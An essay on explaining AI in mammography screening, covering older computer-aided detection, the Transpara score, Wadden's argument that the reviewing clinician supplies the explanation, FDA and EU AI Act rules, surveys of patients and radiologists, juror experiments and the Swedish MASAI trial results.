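# Clinicians and AI working together as a way to explain medical AI, with mammography screening as the main case

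## How mammograms are read and what counts as an explanation

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that analyse medical images help doctors look for cancer, bleeding and other conditions. Most return a score or a mark on the image but give no reason that a person could check. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, therefore describes most AI models in radiology as "black boxes". One proposed remedy is to leave the system as it is and pair it with a clinician, who looks at the same case, accepts or rejects the output, and gives reasons for the decision.

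Breast cancer screening is a good place to test that remedy because radiologists read very large numbers of similar images, and biopsies and cancer registries later show who had cancer. Each year, about 2.3 million women are diagnosed with breast cancer and about 0.7 million die from it, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological*. Mammography, an X-ray of the breast, is the only screening test proven to lower breast cancer mortality.

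### From four images to a biopsy

The Swedish national programme invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every eighteen months to two years. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in medical images, then search them for small signs: specks of calcium, a dense mass, or a mass with an irregular or spiky edge. Conti and colleagues divide the mistakes not caused by faulty equipment into perceptual errors, where the radiologist does not see the abnormality, and cognitive errors, where she sees it but misjudges it.

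European guidelines call for double reading, which Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) describe in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* as independent readings by two breast radiologists. In practice, the readings are not always independent. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. They cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading takes a great deal of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of radiologists. In 2008, it was standard in at least twelve European countries but not widely adopted in the United States, according to the trial report *Single Reading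 with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008).

A reader who finds a case difficult can refer it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. The reading ends with either no suspicion of malignancy or a recall. A recalled woman comes back for further tests, and if the suspicion persists, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. A pathologist then examines the tissue and determines whether she has cancer.

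### Ten thousand women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading in Sweden. Its control group, whose mammograms radiologists read without AI, gives a picture of normal screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted 52,872 women in that group, 1,027 recalls and 262 cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the cancers that screening had not found, 1.76 per 1,000 women. Scaled to 10,000 women and rounded to whole people, the figures look like this:

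| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 144 | 194 |
| Cleared | 18 | 9,788 | 9,806 |
| All | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is the share of all screened women the programme calls back, here 194 in 10,000, or 1.9 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, 50 of 194 or about 26 per cent, so about three in four recalls are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the readers flag, 50 of 68 or about 74 per cent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer they clear, 9,788 of 9,932 or about 98.5 per cent.

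The 18 women with cancer whom the readers cleared have interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so programmes monitor their number closely. In retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. In the example, that would be four or five women whose cancer a reader could have seen.

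Recall rates are higher in Germany and the United States. *PRAIM Studie*, a large German study, gives a recall rate of 38.3 per 1,000 for women screened without AI, about twice the Swedish figure. In American community practice, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, found a specificity of 91.4 per cent for radiologists who worked without the software, which means 86 false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Their higher sensitivity, 87.3 per cent, does not show that American radiologists miss fewer cancers than Swedish ones, because the American researchers followed women for at most twelve months and the Swedish ones for up to two years. Longer follow-up finds more interval cancers, which lowers the measured sensitivity.

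Errors are hard to notice because breast cancer is rare among screened women. Someone who cleared all 10,000 women would be right about 9,932 of them, or 99.3 per cent, while the radiologists were right about 9,838, or 98.4 per cent. Clearing everyone gives higher accuracy but finds no cancers, which is why researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Because so few of the women screened have cancer, radiologists would also struggle to notice a change in how many cancers are missed. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year meets about 34 women with cancer. If new software caused the programme to miss one in ten of the cancers it now finds, that would add two or three missed cancers to her year, scattered among thousands of correct clearances. Follow-up tests reveal her false alarms, but a missed cancer may surface more than a year later. About one in 545 of the women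 she clears has cancer, so she cannot learn from experience alone whether a machine's low score is reliable. The Swedish researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to show that AI support raised the interval cancer rate by no more than a fifth.

### Older computer-aided detection

Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), is older than the current AI systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. The radiologist read the images first, then looked at the program's marks and decided which deserved attention. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a technical review, the FDA required this order, and radiologists were not to drop their own finding because the program had not marked it.

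Early results were encouraging. The same review describes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21 per cent of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77 per cent. In another early study, introducing CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5 per cent and the recall rate from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent. In 2001 American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5 per cent of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74 per cent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

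Later studies of everyday practice did not find the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review of the field, describes two of them. One, at community facilities between 1998 and 2002, found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. The other, from 2011, found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity. A defender of CAD could reply that the radiologists in these studies were still learning to use it and were working partly with outdated film.

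Lehman and colleagues responded to that reply by studying only digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, and specificity hardly differed. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. CAD was associated with more findings of ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), but not with more invasive cancers.

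Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3 per cent) than without it (89.6 per cent). The researchers advised caution about this subgroup finding, and the study was observational, so differences between clinics could explain some of the gap. To explain how CAD might lower sensitivity, they cited an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when the program had left it unmarked.

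Throughout these years, a radiologist judged every mark the program made before it could affect a patient's care. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would find one extra cancer in 1,000 women and produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. Marks came without reasons, so the radiologist had to find a reason in the image for each one or dismiss it. A clinician's review was evidently not enough to make the output useful.

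### What a newer AI system adds

Engineers of older CAD chose which image features the program would measure. Current systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns its own features from examples. The network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. The Swedish trial used Transpara, a system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, which included over 10,000 cancers with labels based on biopsy results. They also marked regions on earlier mammograms where radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

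During training, the network takes an image and calculates a score. A training program compares the score with the known outcome, cancer or no cancer, and shifts the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. If *f*(*x*, *w*) is the score for image *x* under weights *w*, and *y* is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, the goal is to find the weights that minimize the sum of the errors *L*(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*) over all examples.

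That sum does not measure how the network reached its answers. A network with low error has found some pattern in the pixels that goes with cancer, but the pattern may not be one that radiologists have a word for, or even a sign of disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes chest X-ray models for collapsed lung that had learned to recognise the drain doctors insert to treat it. Mammography models trained on images from one manufacturer's machines had picked up traits of those machines, and they did worse on other equipment. Such a model can perform very well at one hospital and then do worse at another.

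Transpara first gives the radiologist a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. The makers set the scale so that each level holds about a tenth of screening examinations. A 10 therefore means that the examination ranks among the most suspicious tenth. It does not mean that cancer is likely. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which level 10 contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening and 45 per cent of the interval cancers. If those shares held for the 10,000 women above, about 52 of the 1,000 women with a 10 would have cancer, or roughly 5 per cent. About 16 of the other 9,000 women would have it, fewer than two per 1,000. This calculation is rough because it applies shares from one set of women to another, but it shows how much a rank can differ from a probability. A score counts as a probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes and found,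 for example, that about 5 in 100 of the women given a 5 per cent chance do have cancer.

For examinations with a score of 8 or more, Transpara also marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 98. Hernström and colleagues include an image from one such examination. Transpara had scored the examination 10, circled a small mass with a spiky edge, and given that region a score of 84. The radiologists recalled the woman, and she had an invasive cancer five millimetres across that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

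Some AI systems add a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score, as estimated by a separate calculation after the system has produced it. A heatmap is easy to confuse with a mark, which is part of the system's output and shows the reader where to look.

### Four things called an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of that woman's case could want to know why the system produced an 84. The answer lies in the network's weights and the image's pixels. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of getting at it. One is to build a model whose steps a person can follow, and the other is to apply a separate method to a finished network and approximate what influenced it. The review for radiologists warns that such an approximation can be plausible, meaning that it fits what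 a clinician expects, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects the calculation the model performed. It can also be faithful without being plausible. The same warning applies to a radiologist's own account. The spikes she sees in the circled spot give her a good reason to worry, but she cannot tell from the image whether the network reacted to them, to the brightness of the spot or to a quirk of the X-ray machine. Even if she describes the breast correctly, she may be wrong about what the network reacted to.

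Another person might ask whether the 84 was right. That depends on whether the woman had cancer, which her diagnosis established without anyone looking inside the network. For women whom the readers clear, the answer can come only later, from a cancer registry. Until then, a radiologist's reading is also evidence, provided she forms her own view and does not follow the machine's advice without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Knowing how the system produced its output does not establish whether the output was right, because a model can use the right part of the image and still misclassify it.

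A radiologist can give reasons for recalling a woman in terms her colleagues share, such as the mass, its edge and its size, and they can dispute those reasons at a consensus meeting. But under the Swedish protocol, readers also had to recall women with scores in the top 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When a radiologist recalls a woman from that group, part of her reason may be the score itself, and explaining her decision would then also require explaining how the network produced that score.

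Patients need a different explanation. A woman with a recall letter wants to know what the readers saw, how likely it is to be cancer, what happens next and perhaps whether software played a part. Based on figures from ordinary Swedish screening, her chance of having cancer is roughly one in four, which a score out of ten does not tell her. Borra and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot justify or contest recommendations they do not understand, and that opaque systems may undermine informed consent. A doctor can tell a patient much that is true and useful without knowing how the network calculates, but should explain why the software flagged the image only if she knows the reason.

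A clinician who works with an AI system is well placed to give reasons for her own decision and to talk to the patient. She can also help check whether the system's output is right, if the arrangement leaves her free and able to disagree with it. She cannot see how the network reached its score unless someone builds a way to show it. For each arrangement, we should ask which of these explanations it provides in practice, and whether doctors, patients or regulators accept one in place of another.

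## The proposal that the clinician supplies the explanation

A doctor must normally get a patient's informed consent before testing or treating her, which means the patient must understand what she is agreeing to. Software that gives no reasons seems to threaten informed consent, because a doctor cannot pass on an explanation she does not have. The clinical ethicist Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat disappears if a clinician reads the case after the AI and has the final say.

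### Wadden's argument

Wadden calls the worry the "Understanding Objection", a dilemma he pieced together from several authors, none of whom states it in full. If the AI system is a black box, the doctor cannot say how it reached its result, so the patient cannot understand the result well enough to consent. If the system shows all its workings, the detail may overwhelm the patient and expose private data, and its developers may have given up some accuracy to make it transparent. Either way, doctors seem to have no ethical basis for using it.

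Wadden replies that the dilemma leaves out the clinician. His argument runs as follows:

1. Informed consent requires the patient to understand the information that bears on her decision.
2. She gets that information from a clinician, who puts it in terms she can follow. Doctors already obtain consent this way for complex blood tests and genetic assays.
3. A clinician who examines the same images as the AI, using its output as a guide, can form her own view of the diagnosis.
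4. If she agrees with the system, she can explain the diagnosis to the patient. If she disagrees, she can overrule the system and say why.
5. The patient can therefore understand enough to consent, whether the system is a black box or a transparent one.

His condition for the fourth step is that the clinician "can understand the reasons for a specific diagnosis". He also expects her to question the system's recommendations even when she agrees with them. He does not settle how much a patient has to understand, because he thinks the argument works whether patients need a general grasp or technical detail.

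Wadden argues that patients need the clinician because they could not consent on the basis of a black box's unexplained output, and an average patient could not interpret a transparent system without help. This answers a possible objection from an enthusiast for AI, that the clinician is unnecessary because the patient makes the final decision.

### Why he wants the human to read second

Wadden discusses a 2020 study by McKinney and colleagues, whose mammography system could have cut the second reader's workload in double reading by 88 per cent. McKinney and colleagues suggested that AI might take over the second reading, but Wadden thinks this is the wrong place for it.

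His reasons come largely from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who reviewed two experiments in which pathologists classified images of tissue, some with the help of an algorithm's analysis. In one experiment, experts benefited only when they had been unsure, while novices benefited regardless of their confidence. Grote and Berens warn that the benefit depends on the algorithm being right. A wrong analysis can make an expert doubt a correct verdict, and novices may come to rely on the algorithm too much.

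They also worry about defensive medicine, in which doctors act to protect themselves from lawsuits or complaints. If the hospital has installed the AI as a check on the doctor, overruling it looks reckless. She may follow its reading against her own judgement, and the hospital may press her to.

Wadden therefore proposes that the AI read first and the clinician check its reading. If she disagrees, she can point both to her own reading and to the AI's output. His example is RapidAI, software that alerts doctors to possible blocked blood vessels in the brains of stroke patients. Eight human readers, some with less than a year's experience in advanced stroke imaging, did better than the software in a comparison on 500 sets of images. The software could still save time by flagging possible blockages first, provided a doctor then looks at the scan.

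He admits that novices might still defer to the machine under his arrangement. Experienced clinicians may do so too, since they also tend to follow a wrong answer if they see it before forming their own view. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, whom Wadden also discusses, instead propose that the clinician go first and get a second human opinion whenever the machine's answer contradicts hers. This is close to what a consensus meeting already does in breast screening.

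### When the score is the reason

To test the argument, suppose that an AI system gives three women's mammograms its highest score and circles a spot on each. The radiologist sees a small mass with a spiky edge on Anna's, so she recalls Anna and can tell her why. She recognises the spot on Britta's as a harmless lymph node, so she clears Britta and could defend that decision to a colleague. Wadden's argument works for both women because the radiologist can explain her decisions without knowing how the system calculated its score.

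The radiologist sees only ordinary tissue inside the circle on Carin's mammogram. She cannot rule out that the system has picked up something real, so she recalls Carin to be safe. If Carin asks what the doctors saw, an honest answer would be that they saw nothing definite and that the software rated the image as highly suspicious. The radiologist can explain her caution, but she does not understand why the software gave that rating, so the case does not meet Wadden's own condition.

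Cases like Carin's matter a great deal to his proposal because he defends the use of AI partly by arguing that it can diagnose from information a human could not have seen or might have missed. A radiologist may easily see a missed sign once the software has circled it. But if she still cannot see it, she cannot explain the diagnosis, and these are the cancers she could not have found without the software.

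Wadden writes of the AI's "notes" as though a colleague had left them, but a score and a circle give the clinician very little information. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, point out that a physician cannot exchange arguments with a decision-support system as they could with another physician who disagreed. They think this remains true even when a separate method makes the system's result easier to interpret.

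They also give two conditions for moral responsibility: control over a decision and knowledge of what one is doing. A clinician with the last word appears to have control, but it is incomplete because the developers' choice of training data can affect her diagnosis without her knowing. Her knowledge is weaker, since she can judge the system's output only to a limited extent and may not notice when it is faulty. Wadden's arrangement therefore gives her the authority to overrule the system without helping her judge when to use it.

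His comparison with blood tests suggests a solution. Few doctors could explain the chemistry of a blood test to a patient, but they can explain what the result means because laboratories have measured how often the test is right. Similarly, Carin's radiologist could tell her how many women with a score like hers turn out to have cancer, and that further images should show whether she does. That account would be truthful, and Carin could base a decision on it.

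However, it depends on tests of the system against known outcomes (validation) rather than on the radiologist's understanding of the image, and a well-written letter could convey it just as well. The blood-test comparison therefore supports consent in Carin's case, but anyone who relies on it has to give up the claim that the clinician supplies the reasons.

*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) describes researchers who would judge AI systems by their tested performance alone. They note that doctors already use treatments without knowing exactly how they work. Gerdes thinks doctors and patients also need an explanation of the output, even if it is only an approximation.

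Gerdes supports this with a case from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An accurate, validated system ranks the treatments open to a breast cancer patient and recommends removing both breasts, without giving a reason. Gerdes argues that the physician cannot responsibly decide on that basis and that the patient cannot give informed consent. The case is persuasive because the right choice depends partly on the patient. She might accept a somewhat higher risk to keep her breasts, but she cannot tell from the ranking how much higher it would be.

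Gerdes's example at the other end is an algorithm that a Danish hospital uses to score knee arthritis and sort patients referred for a scan by their family doctors. She accepts a black box there because little is at stake. A recall from breast screening lies between the two. It brings worry, more images and sometimes a needle biopsy, but the follow-up tests do not depend on the AI being right. If a surgeon later proposes an operation, it will be because of what a pathologist found in the tissue. A score with a known error rate could therefore be enough for Carin to agree to further tests, though not to surgery.

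A woman consents to screening before anyone has read her mammogram, so nobody can yet explain the result to her. At that point, she can learn who or what will read her images and how often they make mistakes.

### The American rule on independent review

American law contains an idea much like Wadden's. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices. The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

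Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heartbeat trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

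The last criterion is close to Wadden's condition, and the FDA describes what a maker should provide to meet it. The clinician should get a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of the studies that tested it. For each patient, she should also learn about missing or corrupted data, and it helps to see how the software applied its logic, for instance by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. The agency does not ask for every step of the calculation.

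Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it properly. The FDA cites automation bias here, and says it can also lead clinicians to do nothing because no prompt appeared.

Image analysis software fails the first criterion, however well its results are explained. The FDA lists computer-aided detection among the functions that remain devices, and even a program that only measures a suspected nodule is a device. The agency cites the wording of the statute and its many years of regulating such products as devices, rather than a theory of explanation.

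In one of the FDA's examples, a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommendation can be exempt from device regulation, but it becomes a device if it also analyses the image to produce the findings. In another, a program uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and *BRCA1* gene status to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms. This program may be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the suggestion.

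This fits the difference between Anna's case and Carin's. A doctor can look up whether a woman with a *BRCA1* mutation should have more frequent mammograms, but has no comparable way to check a score a network calculated from pixels. A company that sells mammography software in the United States therefore cannot avoid device regulation by promising that a radiologist will check every result.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and replaced the new version on 29 January. According to the National Law Review, the revision dropped most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion. The agency now considers urgency mainly when it assesses whether a clinician could review the advice independently. The guidance is not legally binding, but the four criteria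 are part of the statute.

### Oversight and explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices such as mammography software as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 13, which Gerdes quotes, requires the systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

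These duties give the radiologist the powers Wadden wants her to have, but do not guarantee that she will use them well. Even when the maker provides a way to reject a score, she has to recognise that the score is wrong, and in experiments clinicians often fail to do so.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). A clinician could often do this without knowing how the network calculates.

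But a woman recalled after a mammogram will generally not have this right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That annex lists uses such as recruitment and predicting criminal offences. Mammography software instead counts as high-risk because it falls under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

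The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an older right to information about the logic of automated decisions. AlgoSoc argues in a legal commentary that this right takes precedence and that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR right does not apply. The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so a patient may fall outside it too if a radiologist really makes the decision. Wadden relies on the clinician to provide the explanation, but the clinician's involvement can then weaken the patient's legal claim to one.

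The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for medical devices. In July 2026 it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* of the Act sets 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems under Annex I, and the law firm Cobalt lists medical devices among these systems. Chen (2026), in *Medical Device AI Now Has Until August 2028*, a guide for manufacturers, describes this as a twelve-month delay and includes human oversight among the things they should prepare. High-risk systems under Annex III have an earlier deadline, 2 December 2027.

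A European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the EU's medical device laws the primary framework for AI medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. For now, a European hospital that buys mammography software cannot rely on Article 14 to ensure that its radiologists can oversee it.

### What patients and radiologists asked for

Surveys show fairly clearly that people want a doctor involved, but less clearly whether they want the doctor to explain the AI. In April 2020, researchers led by Yfke Ongena at the University of Groningen surveyed 922 Dutch women aged 16 to 75. Ridley reports in *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?* that 77.8 per cent agreed that a radiologist should also look at a mammogram that a computer examines.

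Ongena's team found most support for having a radiologist read first and an AI system second, the reverse of Wadden's order. Still, only 37.6 per cent supported this arrangement, and 37.1 per cent were neutral. On responsibility for an error by the AI, 39.2 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that the radiologist would be responsible, and 44.6 per cent were neutral about the software developer's responsibility.

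Gerdes reports that people in Denmark, when ranking several demands, put physicians' responsibility for treatment first, explainability second and tests for discrimination third. A later study she cites found that people want to know when AI has played a part and want a human to make the final decision. Wadden's arrangement meets the demand for responsibility better than the demand for explainability, because a physician can take responsibility for Carin's recall without being able to explain the score behind it.

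Radiologists want explanations too. For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging online in late 2021, and 47 replied. Of these, 53.2 per cent would trust an AI assessment to a high or somewhat high degree, and 38.3 per cent were uncertain.

The researchers also asked which information would help them decide whether to trust an assessment. The shares who said it would help to a high or somewhat high degree were:

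| Information | Share of radiologists |
|---|---|
| How the system keeps learning once in use | 83.0% |
| Which training data the developers used | 76.6% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74.5% |
| What would have to differ for another score | 59.6% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36.2% |

The third row poses a difficulty for Wadden's proposal, because three in four of the clinicians he expects to supply the explanation said that receiving one would help them. The survey also found that 66 per cent felt competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct, but it did not test whether they were. More than half of those who had already used AI in screening said they had received little of the information they needed to review its accuracy, or were unsure whether they had received it.

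The radiologists' written comments show that they disagreed about what the job involves. One compared AI to magnetic resonance imaging, whose physics few radiologists understand, and thought that explaining the score was not really a radiologist's task. Another saw no need to look into these details once the authorities had approved the technology. Others wanted to know much more about the evidence for the system's accuracy. Wadden's argument depends on radiologists who want more than validation, but the first two are content to rely on it.

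The Dutch women and the Swedish radiologists gave these answers several years ago, before anyone had published a randomised trial of AI-supported screening, and many of the radiologists had never worked with AI. Opinions may have shifted since. The Swedish sample was also small, and the radiologists who replied may have been more interested in AI than those who did not.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

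In Wadden's account, the clinician must be free to disagree with the AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied how disagreeing might hurt her in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 American adults acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality and whose patient was harmed.

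Bernstein's team randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One version had no AI. In the others, the radiologist had used an AI system that either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants were also told how often the system made mistakes. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found what she missed. AZmed, which sells radiology software, puts the share who blamed her in that situation at 72.9 per cent.

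Participants judged the radiologist less severely when they were told the AI's error rate. This makes sense, because an alarm from a system that raises many false alarms is weak evidence that the radiologist was careless. By the rough calculation for Swedish screening, about 95 of every 100 women with Transpara's top score do not have cancer.

Without such information, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to recall every woman the software flags. This is the defensive medicine that Grote and Berens predicted, and it would produce more recalls like Carin's. Wadden believed his order would protect clinicians from this pressure because the human would be checking the AI. But participants in this experiment treated the AI's finding as evidence against the radiologist who had rejected it.

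A second experiment, reported in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, directly tested the order in which the radiologist read the scan and saw the AI's result. It had 282 participants read about a malpractice case. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI had flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist had wrongly called it normal. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it on her own first and again after seeing the AI's result.

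Participants were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, according to an interview with Bernstein in AJMC (2026). That radiologist read the scan after the AI had, which is essentially the order Wadden recommends. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order, because the other radiologist looked at the scan twice, which may have seemed more careful to participants. Reading a written case is also very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses on both sides.

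In the version with two readings, the radiologist forms her own opinion before she sees the AI's result, and she still makes the final decision. The FDA required the same sequence for older computer-aided detection programs. Bernstein acknowledges that reading twice takes longer and leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the legal risk. A screening programme that bought AI because it is short of radiologists may have trouble finding that time.

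## The Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening

Radiologists in a screening programme would have more time for careful reading if two of them no longer had to read every mammogram. MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, tested one way to arrange this. An AI system scored each examination, and only those with the highest scores went to a second reader.

### Who read what, and what they saw

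Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. That left 105,934 women, 19 of whom Hernström and colleagues excluded from the analysis. Once a woman's images were in the hospital's archive, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women and the radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read the images, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read.

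Random assignment made the two groups similar in age and reasons for screening, which the observational studies of older computer-aided detection could not ensure.

In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that Transpara had scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The scale was meant to give a tenth of examinations a 10, but only 3,800 (7.2 per cent) got one. Of these, 655 scored above 9.8 and were flagged as "extra high risk". The software failed to score 368 examinations, which radiologists read in the usual way.

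The radiologist could see the software's score in her worklist before she opened the images. Marks on suspicious regions were hidden at first, and she was instructed to switch them on at the end of her reading. She therefore formed a view knowing how suspicious the software rated the examination, but not which regions it had marked.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the AI's output before the consensus meeting. Hiding it until then is one way to limit automation bias, but they wanted to use the bias, so the radiologist's reading was not meant to be an independent check on the score. The researchers expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew that cancer was rare among low scores, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common among high scores.

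### Less reading and more cancers found

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists made 44.2 per cent fewer readings in the AI group, almost entirely because one radiologist instead of two read examinations with scores from 1 to 9. The researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would send more cases to consensus meetings, but the share was almost the same in both groups (3.8 against 3.7 per cent). Lång and colleagues did not time the work, but they estimated that, for the first 80,000 women, the AI group took 4.6 months less of one radiologist's time, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

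Using fewer readers could have led to more missed cancers, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have halted the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The check showed 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, treats it as evidence only that detection had not declined.

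In the whole trial, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 without it, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). They recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not always benefit women, because some cases are overdiagnosed, meaning the cancer grows so slowly that it would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were invasive, measured two centimetres or less and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, none of them in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I (100 against 67), whose cells look most like normal ones.

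The advantage in cancer detection grew from 20 per cent at the safety check to 29 per cent at the end. The increase could be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software. They may also have come to trust it more as follow-up tests on recalled women confirmed its warnings, though these tests gave them no feedback on the cancers they had missed.

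### What the score meant for a recalled woman

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Subtracting the flagged women from the others with a 10 gives this table:

| Score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 36,815 | 440 | 36 | 8% |
| 10, no flag | 2,385 | 227 | 72 | 32% |
| 10, flagged | 490 | 189 | 136 | 72% |

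Carin's radiologist could give her figures like these, but the 72 per cent is an average that includes women with obvious tumours, so Carin's own chance would probably be lower.

Radiologists had instructions to recall all flagged women except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of flagged women in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues see this as a reason to leave the final decision with radiologists. If the radiologists had recalled all 490 flagged women in the table, total recalls in the AI group at that point would have risen by about a third. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is reviewing the interval cancers to find out which ones readers could have seen.

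Low scores are harder to judge. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or one in about 5,000 examinations, but they may have missed others. If a low score led a radiologist to look less carefully and miss a tumour, the score would seem more reliable than it was until the cancer was diagnosed.

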